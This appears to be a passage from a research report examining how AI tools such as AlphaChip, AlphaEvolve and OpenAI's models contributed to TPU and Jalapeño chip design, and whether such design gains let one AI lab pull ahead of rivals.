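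Google has its own evidence, but others can't check it. In a blind internal study in May 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Goldie and colleagues say that software licences prevent them from publishing the details. *Nature* investigated the complaints and concluded in April 2024 that little in the paper needed correcting, but the critics had not yet tested the pre-trained model.

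The value of pre-training is also unresolved. Cheng and colleagues point out that the *Nature* paper showed a benefit only in running time and in the proxy cost used to estimate layout quality, not in the final chip measurements. In notes from 2022, Google reported that training from scratch gave results as good as the published ones, or better.

Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation*. They say that reinforcement learning has had "some success" in improving placement, but that AI models often fail to adapt to new designs.

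Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are fit for production. The TPU team took a long time to trust them, and would have little reason to risk a multi-billion-dollar project on bad ones. But AlphaChip would give Google a lead over other labs only if it were much better than the best tools those labs can use, and nobody has shown publicly that it is.

### AlphaEvolve

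AlphaEvolve is newer and more general than AlphaChip. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a white paper, describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests determine which ones are kept.

An engineer starts with a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a test that scores the result. AlphaEvolve builds a prompt from earlier versions of the program and their scores, and a language model suggests an edit. AlphaEvolve then applies the edit, runs the test, and saves good versions in a database for use in later prompts. The first version of AlphaEvolve used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for most of the ideas and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

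AlphaEvolve's models can make many mistakes because the tests filter out bad ideas. But the system works only where a computer can score the results, as it can for circuit code and data-center software. This excludes work that needs experiments on real wafers, the source of much of the progress in manufacturing.

Google has reported one hardware result in detail. Its engineers asked AlphaEvolve to reduce the area and power of a circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, which does the bulk of the arithmetic for AI models. AlphaEvolve found some unnecessary bits and rewrote the RTL to remove them. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. Novikov and colleagues don't say how much area or power this saved. They acknowledge that conventional design tools later found the same saving independently, so the finished chip would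 probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

The software results are better documented:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Type | Google's figure |
|---|---|---|
| TPU arithmetic circuit | Hardware | None published |
| Rule for assigning jobs to data-center machines | Software | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute on average |
| Matrix multiplication program used to train Gemini | Software | 23% faster, which cuts Gemini's training time by 1% |
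| Attention program for one AI model on GPUs | Software | 32% faster |

The scheduling rule reduces waste on machines that have run out of memory but still have processor time free, or the reverse. It works with ordinary processors and memory, so it's unclear how much of the 0.7% helps AI training.

The 23% speed-up saves only 1% of training time because the program accounts for only about a twentieth of the total. This saving increases effective compute by about as much as adding 1% more chips. Google would need around 230 such improvements, each compounding on the last, to increase its effective compute tenfold. AlphaEvolve also did the tuning in days. This used to take engineers several months according to the white paper, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

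Novikov and colleagues call these gains "moderate" and say that the feedback loop takes months, but their results came from early-2025 models. AlphaEvolve did worse when they ran it with only a small language model, so better models should find better changes, which could eventually make the loop faster.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, said AlphaEvolve had proposed a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that Google built into its next TPUs. It isn't clear whether he meant a new circuit or the one from 2025, where AlphaEvolve only removed spare bits. Google DeepMind still gave no figure for how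 much any of this improved a chip.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (May 2026) applies AlphaEvolve to software that computes on encrypted data, rather than to the design of the chip.

### How much of the TPU's improvement comes from AI

TPUs have improved greatly, and most of the causes are well known. The table uses figures from Jouppi and colleagues for the five generations that Google built for training. It omits Trillium because they class it as mainly a chip for running models.

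| TPU | Year | Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Chips per supercomputer | Relative performance per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 46 | 700 | 256 | 1 |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 | 900 | 1,024 | 1.8 |
| v4 | 2021 | 275 | 1,200 | 4,096 | 4.9 |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 | 2,765 | 8,960 | 5.2 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 7,300 | 9,216 | 29.3 |

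No published source separates AI's contribution to the TPUs' improvement from other causes. Jouppi and colleagues credit denser manufacturing processes, more and faster HBM, larger calculating units, and better links between chips. They say the basic architecture has barely changed since 2017. They don't mention AlphaChip or AlphaEvolve, although two of them helped lead Ironwood's public presentation and would know if either tool had made a big difference.

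The timing doesn't suggest a large effect either. The speed of a single TPU rose sixfold from 2017 to 2021, before most of the AI-designed layouts reached data centers, and 8.4-fold from 2021 to 2025. Ironwood has two processor dies in each package, which could account for the difference. New training chips haven't started arriving more quickly either. TPU v5p and Ironwood each came two years after the previous training chip, while v3 came only one year after v2.

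Google says TPU v5p contains 15 AlphaChip layouts, but its performance per watt was only 6% better than v4's. AlphaChip may have prevented an even smaller gain, but it clearly didn't produce a big one. Ironwood's performance per watt was almost six times v5p's. About half of that improvement came from counting 8-bit calculations, which Ironwood, unlike v5p, can do twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

As a rough estimate, AI-designed layouts and circuits could account for about 6% of Ironwood's speed improvement over v5p. Ironwood is five times as fast as v5p at 16-bit calculations, and the estimate assumes that AI made it 10% faster than it would otherwise have been, which is probably generous. The 6% is measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The true share could be higher if AI also freed engineers to work on the architecture, but there is no public measurement of that.

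Hardware gains also take a long time to reach data centers. According to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026), Google is targeting late 2027 for its eighth-generation TPUs. If those are the first chips with AlphaEvolve's circuit, the circuit will reach data centers about two and a half years after Google announced it. By contrast, the scheduling rule had already been running across Google's data centers for more than a year when Google made that announcement.

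### Renting TPUs to rivals

Google rents TPUs to other companies through its cloud business, including Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with Gemini. Google Cloud announced on October 23, 2025, that Anthropic would get access to up to one million TPUs to train and run Claude. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* values the deal at tens of billions of dollars and forecasts that it will add more than a gigawatt of computing capacity during 2026. If all one million chips were Ironwoods, they would fill about 108 of Google's largest TPU supercomputers. The Next Web reported in 2026 that the deal was growing to 3.5 gigawatts in 2027.

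Because Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, both companies benefit from better chip design. If AI makes the next TPU 10% faster, Anthropic's rented TPUs will be 10% faster too. If Google keeps three TPUs for every one that Anthropic rents, the improvement raises both companies' compute but leaves the ratio at three to one.

But that ratio is largely Google's choice, because Google decides how many TPUs to rent out, when and at what price, within the limits of its contracts and its wafer supply from TSMC. It can also use a new chip first. In August 2025, *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) reported that Google was already deploying the Ironwood TPU on a very large scale. The Next Web reported that Google made it generally available to cloud customers at its 2026 conference, at least four months later, although some customers may have had it sooner.

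Google also has an advantage in using the chips. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* describes DeepMind researchers working directly with TPU engineers on features that Gemini needs. Jouppi and colleagues add that Google can have models tuned for a new TPU on the day it comes out, while outside developers can't start until then. A rival that rents an identical chip may therefore get less out of it at first.

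The design methods are harder to keep from rivals. Google began releasing AlphaChip's code in January 2022, about 17 months after the first listed TPU with AlphaChip layouts went to the foundry. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, has since adapted the method for its own products. Google also now offers AlphaEvolve to outside companies, including the chip-manufacturing startup Substrate, which used it to make its lithography simulations several times faster. Departing employees also take their knowledge with them. AlphaChip's two lead creators have founded their own chip-design company, and Richard Ho, a co-author of the 2020 paper, now runs OpenAI's hardware program.

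Google's chip design advances could also reach its rivals through its partners. According to The Next Web, Broadcom is designing the training version of the eighth-generation TPU, and MediaTek is designing the version for running models. Broadcom also worked on OpenAI's Jalapeño chip.

The Anthropic deal suggests that Google currently values the revenue, and the bigger TPU program it can support, more than keeping its chips from a competitor. That could change if AI design produced a TPU several times better than anything else on the market. Each chip Google rented out would then do more to narrow its lead, so it might keep more of the next generation for itself.

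## OpenAI's Jalapeño: a chip designed with the lab's own models

Google had been making TPUs for years before it used AI to design parts of them. OpenAI had never made a chip when it began hiring hardware engineers in 2024, and within months those engineers were using its language models on the design. Their chip, Jalapeño, does inference, which means it runs models that are already trained. OpenAI didn't design it to train new ones, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out.

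OpenAI presents the chip as part of a feedback loop. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar argues that chips, models and products strengthen one another, and that AI progress compounds fastest when all three improve together. Jalapeño's dates and test results allow a rough check of that claim.

### How long the project took

OpenAI counts nine months from "initial design", a vague starting point, to tape-out. Its engineers were more exact in August at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. The nine months began with the first RTL code, according to ServeTheHome's write-up of their talk, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). By then OpenAI had hired a team and worked out a basic architecture.

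That explains the gap between OpenAI's figure and the 16 months that Shan and colleagues count from the first hire. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) gives a third figure of under 20 months from the initial architecture to the first chip, including time in the factory.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team | Shan and colleagues |
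| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | ServeTheHome |
| About February 2025 | First RTL code | Nine months before tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Shan and colleagues |
| May 2026 | First chips come back from the foundry | Infobae |
| August 2026 | A revised version is in the fab | Shan and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment | OpenAI |
| Late 2027 | Factories deliver most of the planned output | Shan and colleagues |

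These dates fit all three durations, as well as a later post from November 2026 in which OpenAI says it began using its o3-mini model on the design in early 2025. The six months between tape-out and the first chips is about the normal time for wafer processing and packaging.

A few other published dates don't fit. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho said the work started in November 2025, but that is the month the finished design went to the foundry (tape-out). He may have meant November 2024, when the team was working on the architecture. ServeTheHome's project timeline has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running in early 2026, but Ho and Infobae both say the first chips arrived in May. Engineers may have run it in a simulator before then, or the timeline may be only approximate. Shan and colleagues at one point describe their August tests as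 nine months into the program, when they mean nine months after tape-out.

It's harder to say how much time OpenAI saved, because that depends on when the usual 18 months to two years, a norm Ho also uses, begins. Jalapeño was 9 to 15 months faster if it begins with the first RTL code, but only two to eight months faster if it begins when a company hires its team.

AI wasn't responsible for all of that saving, either. Ho said the team made "pragmatic trade-offs" and avoided difficult new technologies such as stacking processor dies. Shan and colleagues, who take the project as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, also credit heavy spending and very good engineers. Broadcom contributed as well. Nobody has designed the same chip without AI, so there is no baseline for the nine months. Ho expects AI to make future chips faster to design than they would be without it, but he wouldn't promise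 nine months again.

The fast schedule may also have weakened the first design. The revised chip, B0, delivers about 25% more performance per watt than the original, A0. Tom's Hardware considers this closer to the gain from a new generation than from an ordinary revision, and suspects that A0 contained oversights. If OpenAI mostly deploys B0 chips, most of the computing will run on the revision rather than on the design that took nine months.

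### What the models did

One of the main tools was XLS, an open-source program that Google originally developed. An engineer describes a component in a language close to ordinary programming, and XLS converts the description into Verilog, a language for writing RTL. This suited language models because much of the design became ordinary code. Engineers could ask a model to analyse, change or write a component, then test the result.

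According to ServeTheHome, the team started without a complete specification. They simulated real AI workloads, changed the RTL, measured the effect on speed, power and area, checked that the circuit still worked, and repeated the process. They were still making major changes on the day of the RTL freeze, after which the code can't change. This flexibility may have been as valuable as the time saved, because AI models change quickly and a team that can alter its chip until late in the project can design for newer models.

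OpenAI has published the most detail about arithmetic circuits. The models worked on the matrix unit, which does most of the multiplication in an AI model, and the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once. They tried different logic for the same calculation and different ways of dividing it into stages that each take one clock cycle. One redesigned multiplier used about 15% less area and took one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder also used about 15% less area and ran at the same speed as before.

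OpenAI estimates that the models' changes together reduced the matrix unit's area by 10% and the vector unit's by 13%. Shan and colleagues had reported 8% for the vector unit in August. The 13% figure covers only standard cells, the small building blocks of logic, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

OpenAI hasn't said how much of the chip these units occupy. If they filled half of it, the changes would free 5 to 6.5% of the total area for more calculating units or memory. That gain would be useful, but it can explain only a small part of Jalapeño's advantage over older Nvidia chips.

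Human designers might also have found these improvements. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the models further improved components people had already optimized, which would have taken human designers weeks. On a short project, a few weeks can determine whether an improvement gets into the chip. The evidence is still better than for AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit, where conventional tools later found the same saving. OpenAI says it has confirmed that its redesigned circuits work in the finished chip.

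AI could save the most time on verification, because it normally takes about half of a project. Ho said his engineers start hundreds of AI agents to work on verification, timing and area, according to *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum Group. He added that this is much less straightforward than writing ordinary software. OpenAI hasn't published how many weeks the agents saved or how many bugs they caught.

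### Programming the finished chip

A new chip needs kernels, small programs that each carry out one kind of calculation on it. Infobae reports that in a test after the chips arrived, OpenAI's models sped up attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of text to the pieces before it. The models raised the speed of this calculation from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical limit in about 40 hours.

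This is a 287-fold improvement, but mostly because the starting point was so low. OpenAI begins with a kernel that gives correct answers and then has AI make it fast. A comparison with human experts is more informative. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than existing expert-written ones for selected parts of OpenAI's GPT-OSS model, so the whole model would speed up by less.

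AI also made it quicker to get new models running. OpenAI's engineers used Codex to prepare three openly available models for Jalapeño within two months, although none was in the original plan. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks. They report that engineers closely guided the early kernel work, and that a stronger internal version of Codex later did more of it alone. For one type of attention that DeepSeek's models use, Codex wrote efficient kernels without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers.

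Nvidia's customers are partly tied to its chips because so much software already runs on them. If AI can write good kernels for a new chip in days, OpenAI can leave Nvidia more easily, but so can every other lab with a good coding model. Better kernels are also a software improvement, so they don't require new chips. AlphaEvolve produced the same kind of gain on TPUs that Google already owned.

### What people and partners did

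OpenAI's hardware team averaged fewer than 100 people during development. They designed the accelerator, its memory system and the network between chips, while Broadcom worked mainly on physical design and manufacturing. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, helped with the boards and racks.

OpenAI used standard EDA software for the final checks before tape-out, such as confirming that every signal arrives on time. Ho said there is "no real alternative today".

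Infobae reports that the team started the project with models such as o3 and ended with much more advanced internal ones, including some that specialised in chip design. Towards the end, precursors of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could work directly in Verilog and were close to operating some design tools on their own. OpenAI hasn't revealed which model did which task. But the first chip taped out in November 2025, so the later models can only have helped with programming and revising it. A project that had them from the start might go faster.

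OpenAI has since tested successive models on two small open-source processors. It asked the models to make each processor execute more instructions per second, and scored any design zero if it failed a correctness check or grew to more than 16 times the original area. With about 112,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors.

All five models in the test did better when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they tried to improve an existing one. OpenAI notes that starting from requirements let the models leave out features of the originals that did little for speed. The processors were simple ones of the kind found in small embedded devices, and the test estimated their speed before physical layout. The test is good evidence that newer models are better at designing circuits, but it doesn't show how many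 months they would take off the design of an AI accelerator.

### Performance against Nvidia's Blackwell chips

OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, to compare Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300. The table gives the most work each system could do per kilowatt and its shortest time to complete a request.

| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's work per watt | Time per request, Jalapeño : Nvidia |
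|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.03 : 1.80 seconds |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 : 5.99 seconds |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 : 5.31 seconds |

OpenAI also reported that, on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño did 104 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300 when both delivered text to each user at the GB300's top speed. The GB300 handles very little work in total at that speed, so the comparison matters mainly for customers who need extremely fast answers.

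Jalapeño's advantage comes from keeping more of its capacity busy, despite a lower peak speed than its Nvidia rival. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists a peak of 13.4 petaflops for 4-bit calculations, compared with 15 for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.) OpenAI divided the processor into 64 slices, each with its own nearby portion of the HBM, so data travels shorter distances and the calculating units spend less time waiting.

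The figures per watt use each chip's official power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by those ratings gives the work done by a single chip. One Jalapeño does only about 0.8 times as much as one GB300 on DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2.5. For a lab that is short of electricity, as Shan and colleagues say OpenAI is, Jalapeño is clearly better. A lab that has plenty of power but can get only a fixed number of finished accelerators would do more work with GB300s. (Each GB300 contains two large processor dies and Jalapeño only one, so a comparison per wafer would favour Jalapeño more.)

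All the figures came from OpenAI. Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that Jalapeño's answers were as accurate as those from Nvidia chips, but they didn't run the full set of tests. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Shan and colleagues consider such requests much easier than the long, many-step tasks of AI agents, for which they had no results. Jalapeño had been running for only three months, though, so its software should still improve.

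Jalapeño also ran without speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. ServeTheHome reports that Jalapeño still did about 1.5 times as much work per watt on DeepSeek R1 as the GB300 did with speculative decoding.

### The comparison with Rubin

To judge whether Jalapeño gives OpenAI a lead, though, the better comparison is with Rubin, Nvidia's next generation after Blackwell, because other labs will be buying Rubin by the time OpenAI can deploy Jalapeño in large numbers. Avcıoğlu (2026) notes in *OpenAI says its 1st custom AI chip surpasses Nvidia systems* that OpenAI didn't test Jalapeño against Rubin. Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair" because Jalapeño and Rubin both use HBM4, the newest generation of memory.

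In their own comparison of published results, Jalapeño without speculative decoding produced more output per megawatt than Rubin with it, and the two were almost equal per dollar of total cost. Speculative decoding typically cuts the cost per token three- to fivefold, so Jalapeño could move ahead on cost once OpenAI adds it. Part of any cost advantage would exist even if AI had played no part in the design, because OpenAI is paying Broadcom's profit margin, which is lower than Nvidia's.

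SemiAnalysis also reports that a Rubin system does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a GB200 system. This doesn't mean Rubin beats Jalapeño, which is only 1.9 times as good as the GB200, because the two comparisons use different GB200 results. The Rubin figure uses results from 2025, when the GB200's software was still immature. OpenAI compared Jalapeño with results from July 2026, after a year of software improvements. Rubin's software will probably improve in the same way, so its position against Jalapeño could change.

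The chips' specifications are also close. Shan and colleagues compare one Jalapeño processor die with one Rubin die of similar size, made on the same TSMC process:

| | Jalapeño (B0) | Rubin, per processor die |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed | 13.4 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops |
| Power | 700 watts | 900 to 1,150 watts |
| Speed per watt | 19 teraflops | 15 to 19 teraflops |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | October 2025 |
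| Status in August 2026 | Test samples | First systems shipping to customers |

Rubin gets about 30% more peak speed from the same amount of silicon, while Jalapeño is at least as energy-efficient. This is remarkable for a lab's first chip, and Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own AI chips for longer with less success. But Jalapeño gives OpenAI only a modest advantage over a rival that buys Rubin.

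Delivery dates reduce the advantage further. Rubin taped out only a month before Jalapeño, yet its first systems were reaching customers in August 2026. Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño's production to grow gradually during 2027, with most of the output near the end of the year. Other labs could therefore add Rubin chips faster than OpenAI adds Jalapeños for much of 2027. OpenAI can buy Rubin too, and plans to keep using Nvidia's chips, so it won't necessarily fall behind, but Jalapeño won't give it much extra compute during that time.

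### Deployment by the end of 2026

In August, Axios reported that OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place in 2026. Shan and colleagues said the next target was 100 megawatts and that OpenAI would gather reliability data with data-center partners through January.

In December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a leased data center. The site is near Austin, Texas, and would be the chip's first large-scale deployment, according to *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced yet that any Jalapeño system is serving customers.

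A rack of 128 Jalapeños and its companion rack of ordinary processors together use about 160 kilowatts. At that rate, 300 megawatts would power around 240,000 chips, or fewer if that total includes cooling.

The effect on OpenAI's total compute depends on which chips it would otherwise have installed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jalapeños use 300 megawatts, a tenth of a lab's electricity. If Jalapeño does 1.7 times as much work per watt as the alternative, which is about its advantage over the GB300, the lab gains 7% more compute for running models. If the alternative is Rubin and Jalapeño is only 1.2 times as efficient, the gain is 2%. To gain much more, OpenAI would have to install Jalapeños across most of its data centers, which would require far more of TSMC's scarce capacity.

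Jalapeño can't directly add compute for training. TechInsights expects OpenAI to keep relying on Nvidia for training, and says the two companies' partnership may account for up to $600 billion of compute by 2030. Jalapeño could still help indirectly by taking over customers' requests, which would free Nvidia chips for training.

### How much faster the cycle could get

Jalapeño's schedule suggests how much the chip technology loop could speed up if design were faster. If design takes nine months and volume production begins 12 months after tape-out, a full cycle takes 21 months. If AI cut design to one month, the cycle would take 13 months, making it 1.6 times as fast. Even instant design would make it only 1.75 times as fast.

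The 12 months and the one-month design are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the time after tape-out:

| From tape-out to volume | Cycle with nine-month design | Cycle with one-month design | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months, the three quarters reported from TSMC | 18 months | 10 months | 1.8 times |
| 12 months, assumed | 21 months | 13 months | 1.6 times |
| 24 months, until most of Jalapeño's output arrives | 33 months | 25 months | 1.3 times |

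Cutting design from nine months to one would therefore speed up Jalapeño's actual cycle by only about a third. A more experienced chip company with more reserved factory capacity would benefit more from the same AI, because it would spend less time waiting.

A faster cycle also helps only if each generation is still a big improvement. Suppose each new chip is 1.7 times as efficient as the last. Efficiency then grows by about 35% a year with a 21-month cycle and about 63% with a 13-month cycle. But part of the improvement comes from new memory and manufacturing processes, which wouldn't arrive sooner if OpenAI finished its design early. For this reason, Ho doubts that OpenAI will run such fast projects back to back. He said he wouldn't want to tape out a chip that was 2% better than the last, because that isn't worth replacing a fleet for.

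OpenAI can overlap its projects instead. Its second-generation chip is approaching tape-out, according to Tom's Hardware, and a third is in development. This lets it release chips more often, but Jalapeño's computing power has contributed almost nothing to the second generation. The models that helped design Jalapeño ran on Nvidia's GPUs, as Shan and colleagues point out, and only lab samples of Jalapeño were running while engineers did most of the work on its successor. AI running on large numbers of Jalapeños could help design the third generation at the earliest.

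The loop would also be weaker than the one in Forethought's model, where better chips help a lab train smarter AI as well as run more copies of it. Jalapeño directly helps only with running more copies.

### What OpenAI can keep to itself

OpenAI doesn't sell Jalapeño, so rivals can't buy it. OpenAI can also design chips for models it hasn't released. A chip architect at Nvidia has to guess what language models will need in two years, while OpenAI's architects can ask the researchers who are building them. OpenAI says that in internal tests, Jalapeño's advantage was larger on the company's own frontier models than on the public ones, but it published no figures.

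One design decision shows how this knowledge can help. Reading a prompt and generating the answer strain different parts of a chip, so some operators use a separate group of chips for each phase. OpenAI built one balanced chip for both because the mix of work changes over time, and a fixed division would leave some chips idle. OpenAI sees those changes every day in the traffic from ChatGPT and Codex.

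This kind of co-design gives OpenAI more of an edge over chip companies than over other leading labs. Google, for example, has long designed TPUs with advice from the people who build Gemini. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño is a general inference chip that handles many kinds of models well, rather than one tailored to OpenAI's own. If so, much of what makes it good would also work for a rival that understood the architecture. OpenAI described that architecture at Hot Chips, and TechInsights has used OpenAI's patents to learn more.

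The internal chip-design models are the more valuable secret. Rivals can't use them, and OpenAI's engineers can work with each new general model before it goes on sale. But OpenAI also earns money by selling models, and Ho told reporters that he wants to use the lessons from Jalapeño to improve them. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI plans to offer business customers the internal version of Codex that wrote the kernels. If it does, its advantage would shrink to a head start of perhaps several months.

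Engineers can take knowledge with them sooner than that. Clive Chan, the second hire on OpenAI's hardware team and a key engineer on Jalapeño, left in June 2026 to join Anthropic's hardware team. Microsoft may also learn a lot, since Broadcom named it as a partner for the first data centers with the chip. OpenAI's announcement doesn't indicate whether Microsoft can buy Jalapeños for itself or reuse the design.

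OpenAI is also applying its methods to AMD's chips. In November it reported improving power, performance or area by up to 14% on parts of AMD's flagship GPU that AMD's engineers had already heavily optimized. OpenAI estimates that this work achieved about a year of normal progress in less than five months. It is also working with Synopsys to train a model to operate Synopsys's design tools. AMD and Synopsys both sell to OpenAI's rivals.

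AMD has already sent a design with some of these changes to be manufactured. If volume production starts about a year later, the chip will arrive in late 2027, around the same time as most of OpenAI's Jalapeños. Any lab could then buy a GPU that OpenAI's models had helped improve.

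## Chip-design tools and services sold to every customer

OpenAI's work on AMD's GPU will reach rival labs in the finished chip. Many design improvements reach them earlier, through new software, ready-made circuits or newly hired engineers. To pull ahead through better chip design, a lab has to improve faster than its competitors can get the same improvements by buying, copying or hiring.

### Design agents from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens

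The three big vendors of electronic design automation (EDA) software have sold AI-assisted tools for years. Their 2026 products are agents that plan a task, run the design tools, read the results and try again without waiting for an engineer. All three announced new agents in July at DAC, a large chip-design conference.

Synopsys (2026) presented an agent that runs the whole verification cycle. It reads the specification and existing tests, writes a test plan, and delegates the work to more specialised agents. It then traces the causes of failures and continues until it reaches a target for coverage, the share of the chip's behaviour that the tests have exercised. Siemens' agents check their own decisions against conventional physics-based tools. Burke (2026), in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, considers these checks the best answer so far to engineers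 who distrust claims of autonomy.

The table lists the vendors' own figures. The Cadence and Siemens figures come from Burke, and the debugging figure comes from a second July announcement by Synopsys (2026). Electronica Azi's *Synopsys Outlines Vision for Engineering the Future* gives the results for the agents Synopsys introduced in March.

| Tool | Task | Vendor's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys verification agent | From test plan to validated RTL | Up to 50 times faster, with 20% more coverage |
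| Synopsys debugging agent | Finding and fixing design failures | 25–40% less time |
| Synopsys front-end agents | Writing RTL and its first tests | Twice the productivity, up to five times in selected cases |
| Cadence ChipStack | Validating RTL | More than 40 times faster |
| Cadence AuraStack | Designing circuit boards and packaging | Simulation up to 20 times faster, time to market up to 2 times |
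| Siemens Solido | Measuring how standard cells perform | 10 times faster |

These tools spread quickly. In July, Synopsys said customers were already evaluating its agents and that it planned to release them in the second half of 2026. AMD was one of the early testers, and Nvidia's engineers were already using AuraStack. If Synopsys keeps to its schedule, the early testers will get a head start of about five months. The vendors also match each other's claims quickly. Cadence announced its 40-fold figure in June, and Synopsys announced its 50-fold figure about six weeks later.

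But the same tool can be more useful to some customers than others. Synopsys lets customers connect their own agents and data, so a company with years of old designs and bug reports can give the agents more to work with. Much design data is private, and Chen and colleagues list the resulting shortage as one of the main obstacles to AI in this field. They suggest research on federated learning, in which companies train a shared model without pooling their data. Until that works, newcomers that buy the same agents will have less design data to draw on.

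### Design-service firms and chips on the open market

Design-service firms such as Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek can carry improvements between competing labs. They reuse their own tested circuit blocks for jobs such as networking and memory access, and they apply what their engineers have learned works on a particular TSMC process. A second customer's wait for a new block depends mostly on when its next chip is due.

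Design firms are unlikely to share a customer's own architecture, because contracts normally forbid it and no lab would hire a firm that passed its designs to competitors. These contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell exactly which know-how belongs to Broadcom and which to Google.

Companies that sell accelerators on the open market spread design gains more completely, because buyers benefit without designing anything. According to Burke, Nvidia is designing its next chips with the new agents. Nvidia keeps its circuit designs secret, but its customers only need it to sell them enough chips.

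A lab can gain only a limited advantage by using commercial chip-design agents on its own chip, because Nvidia and AMD have the same agents, far more experience, and a strong reason to sell the resulting chips to the lab's rivals.

### Open-source tools and engineers who change jobs

Free tools spread fastest because anyone can download them, but they lack much of what advanced chip design needs. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework that connects AI models to chip simulators, layout tools and systems such as AlphaEvolve. Researchers can use it to set up an automated design process without writing all the connecting software themselves. They can also add commercial layout tools if they have the licences.

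A leading-edge design also needs a process design kit (PDK), a set of files describing how transistors behave in a foundry's process and which shapes the foundry can print. Foundries share these files only with customers that agree to keep them secret. Cui and colleagues run AI models in isolated software containers partly to stop them from reading a proprietary PDK by accident.

*From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026) shows how far beginners can get with open tools. It describes a student competition in which 108 teams used language models to extend a small processor. Of the 604 participants, 69% had never used Verilog. Only 22 teams completed all four stages, from writing RTL to physical layout, and the two winning designs went to a factory. The larger had about 6,500 standard cells and used an open 130-nanometre process, while current AI accelerators have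 billions of transistors and use 3-nanometre processes. The competition doesn't show how much the language models helped, because there was no comparison group without AI and the students had mentors.

Engineers who change jobs take knowledge that isn't in the tools or the PDK, such as which ideas a team tried and abandoned. Confidentiality agreements can stop them from taking code or documents, but not from remembering what worked. Clive Chan left OpenAI for Anthropic seven months after Jalapeño's tape-out and before OpenAI had deployed the chip. Anthropic can use his experience at once, but a chip based on it would still take a year or more to reach a data center.

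### Ricursive Intelligence

AI-designed chips will do little to help one lab pull ahead of its rivals if any company can order them. Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up in Palo Alto, wants to make that possible. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, led the creation of AlphaChip at Google and have also worked at Anthropic. DAC's *Ricursive*, the company's profile on the conference website, lists staff from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Nvidia, Cadence and Apple, so Ricursive is an example of knowledge spreading through hiring as well as sales.

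Ricursive Intelligence launched in December 2025 with $35 million from investors, at a valuation of $750 million (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). Less than two months later, the company raised another $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, from investors including Nvidia's venture capital arm (Hawley, 2026, *Ricursive Intelligence Secures $4B Valuation for AI-Driven Chip Design*). It had fewer than ten employees at the time, according to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*.

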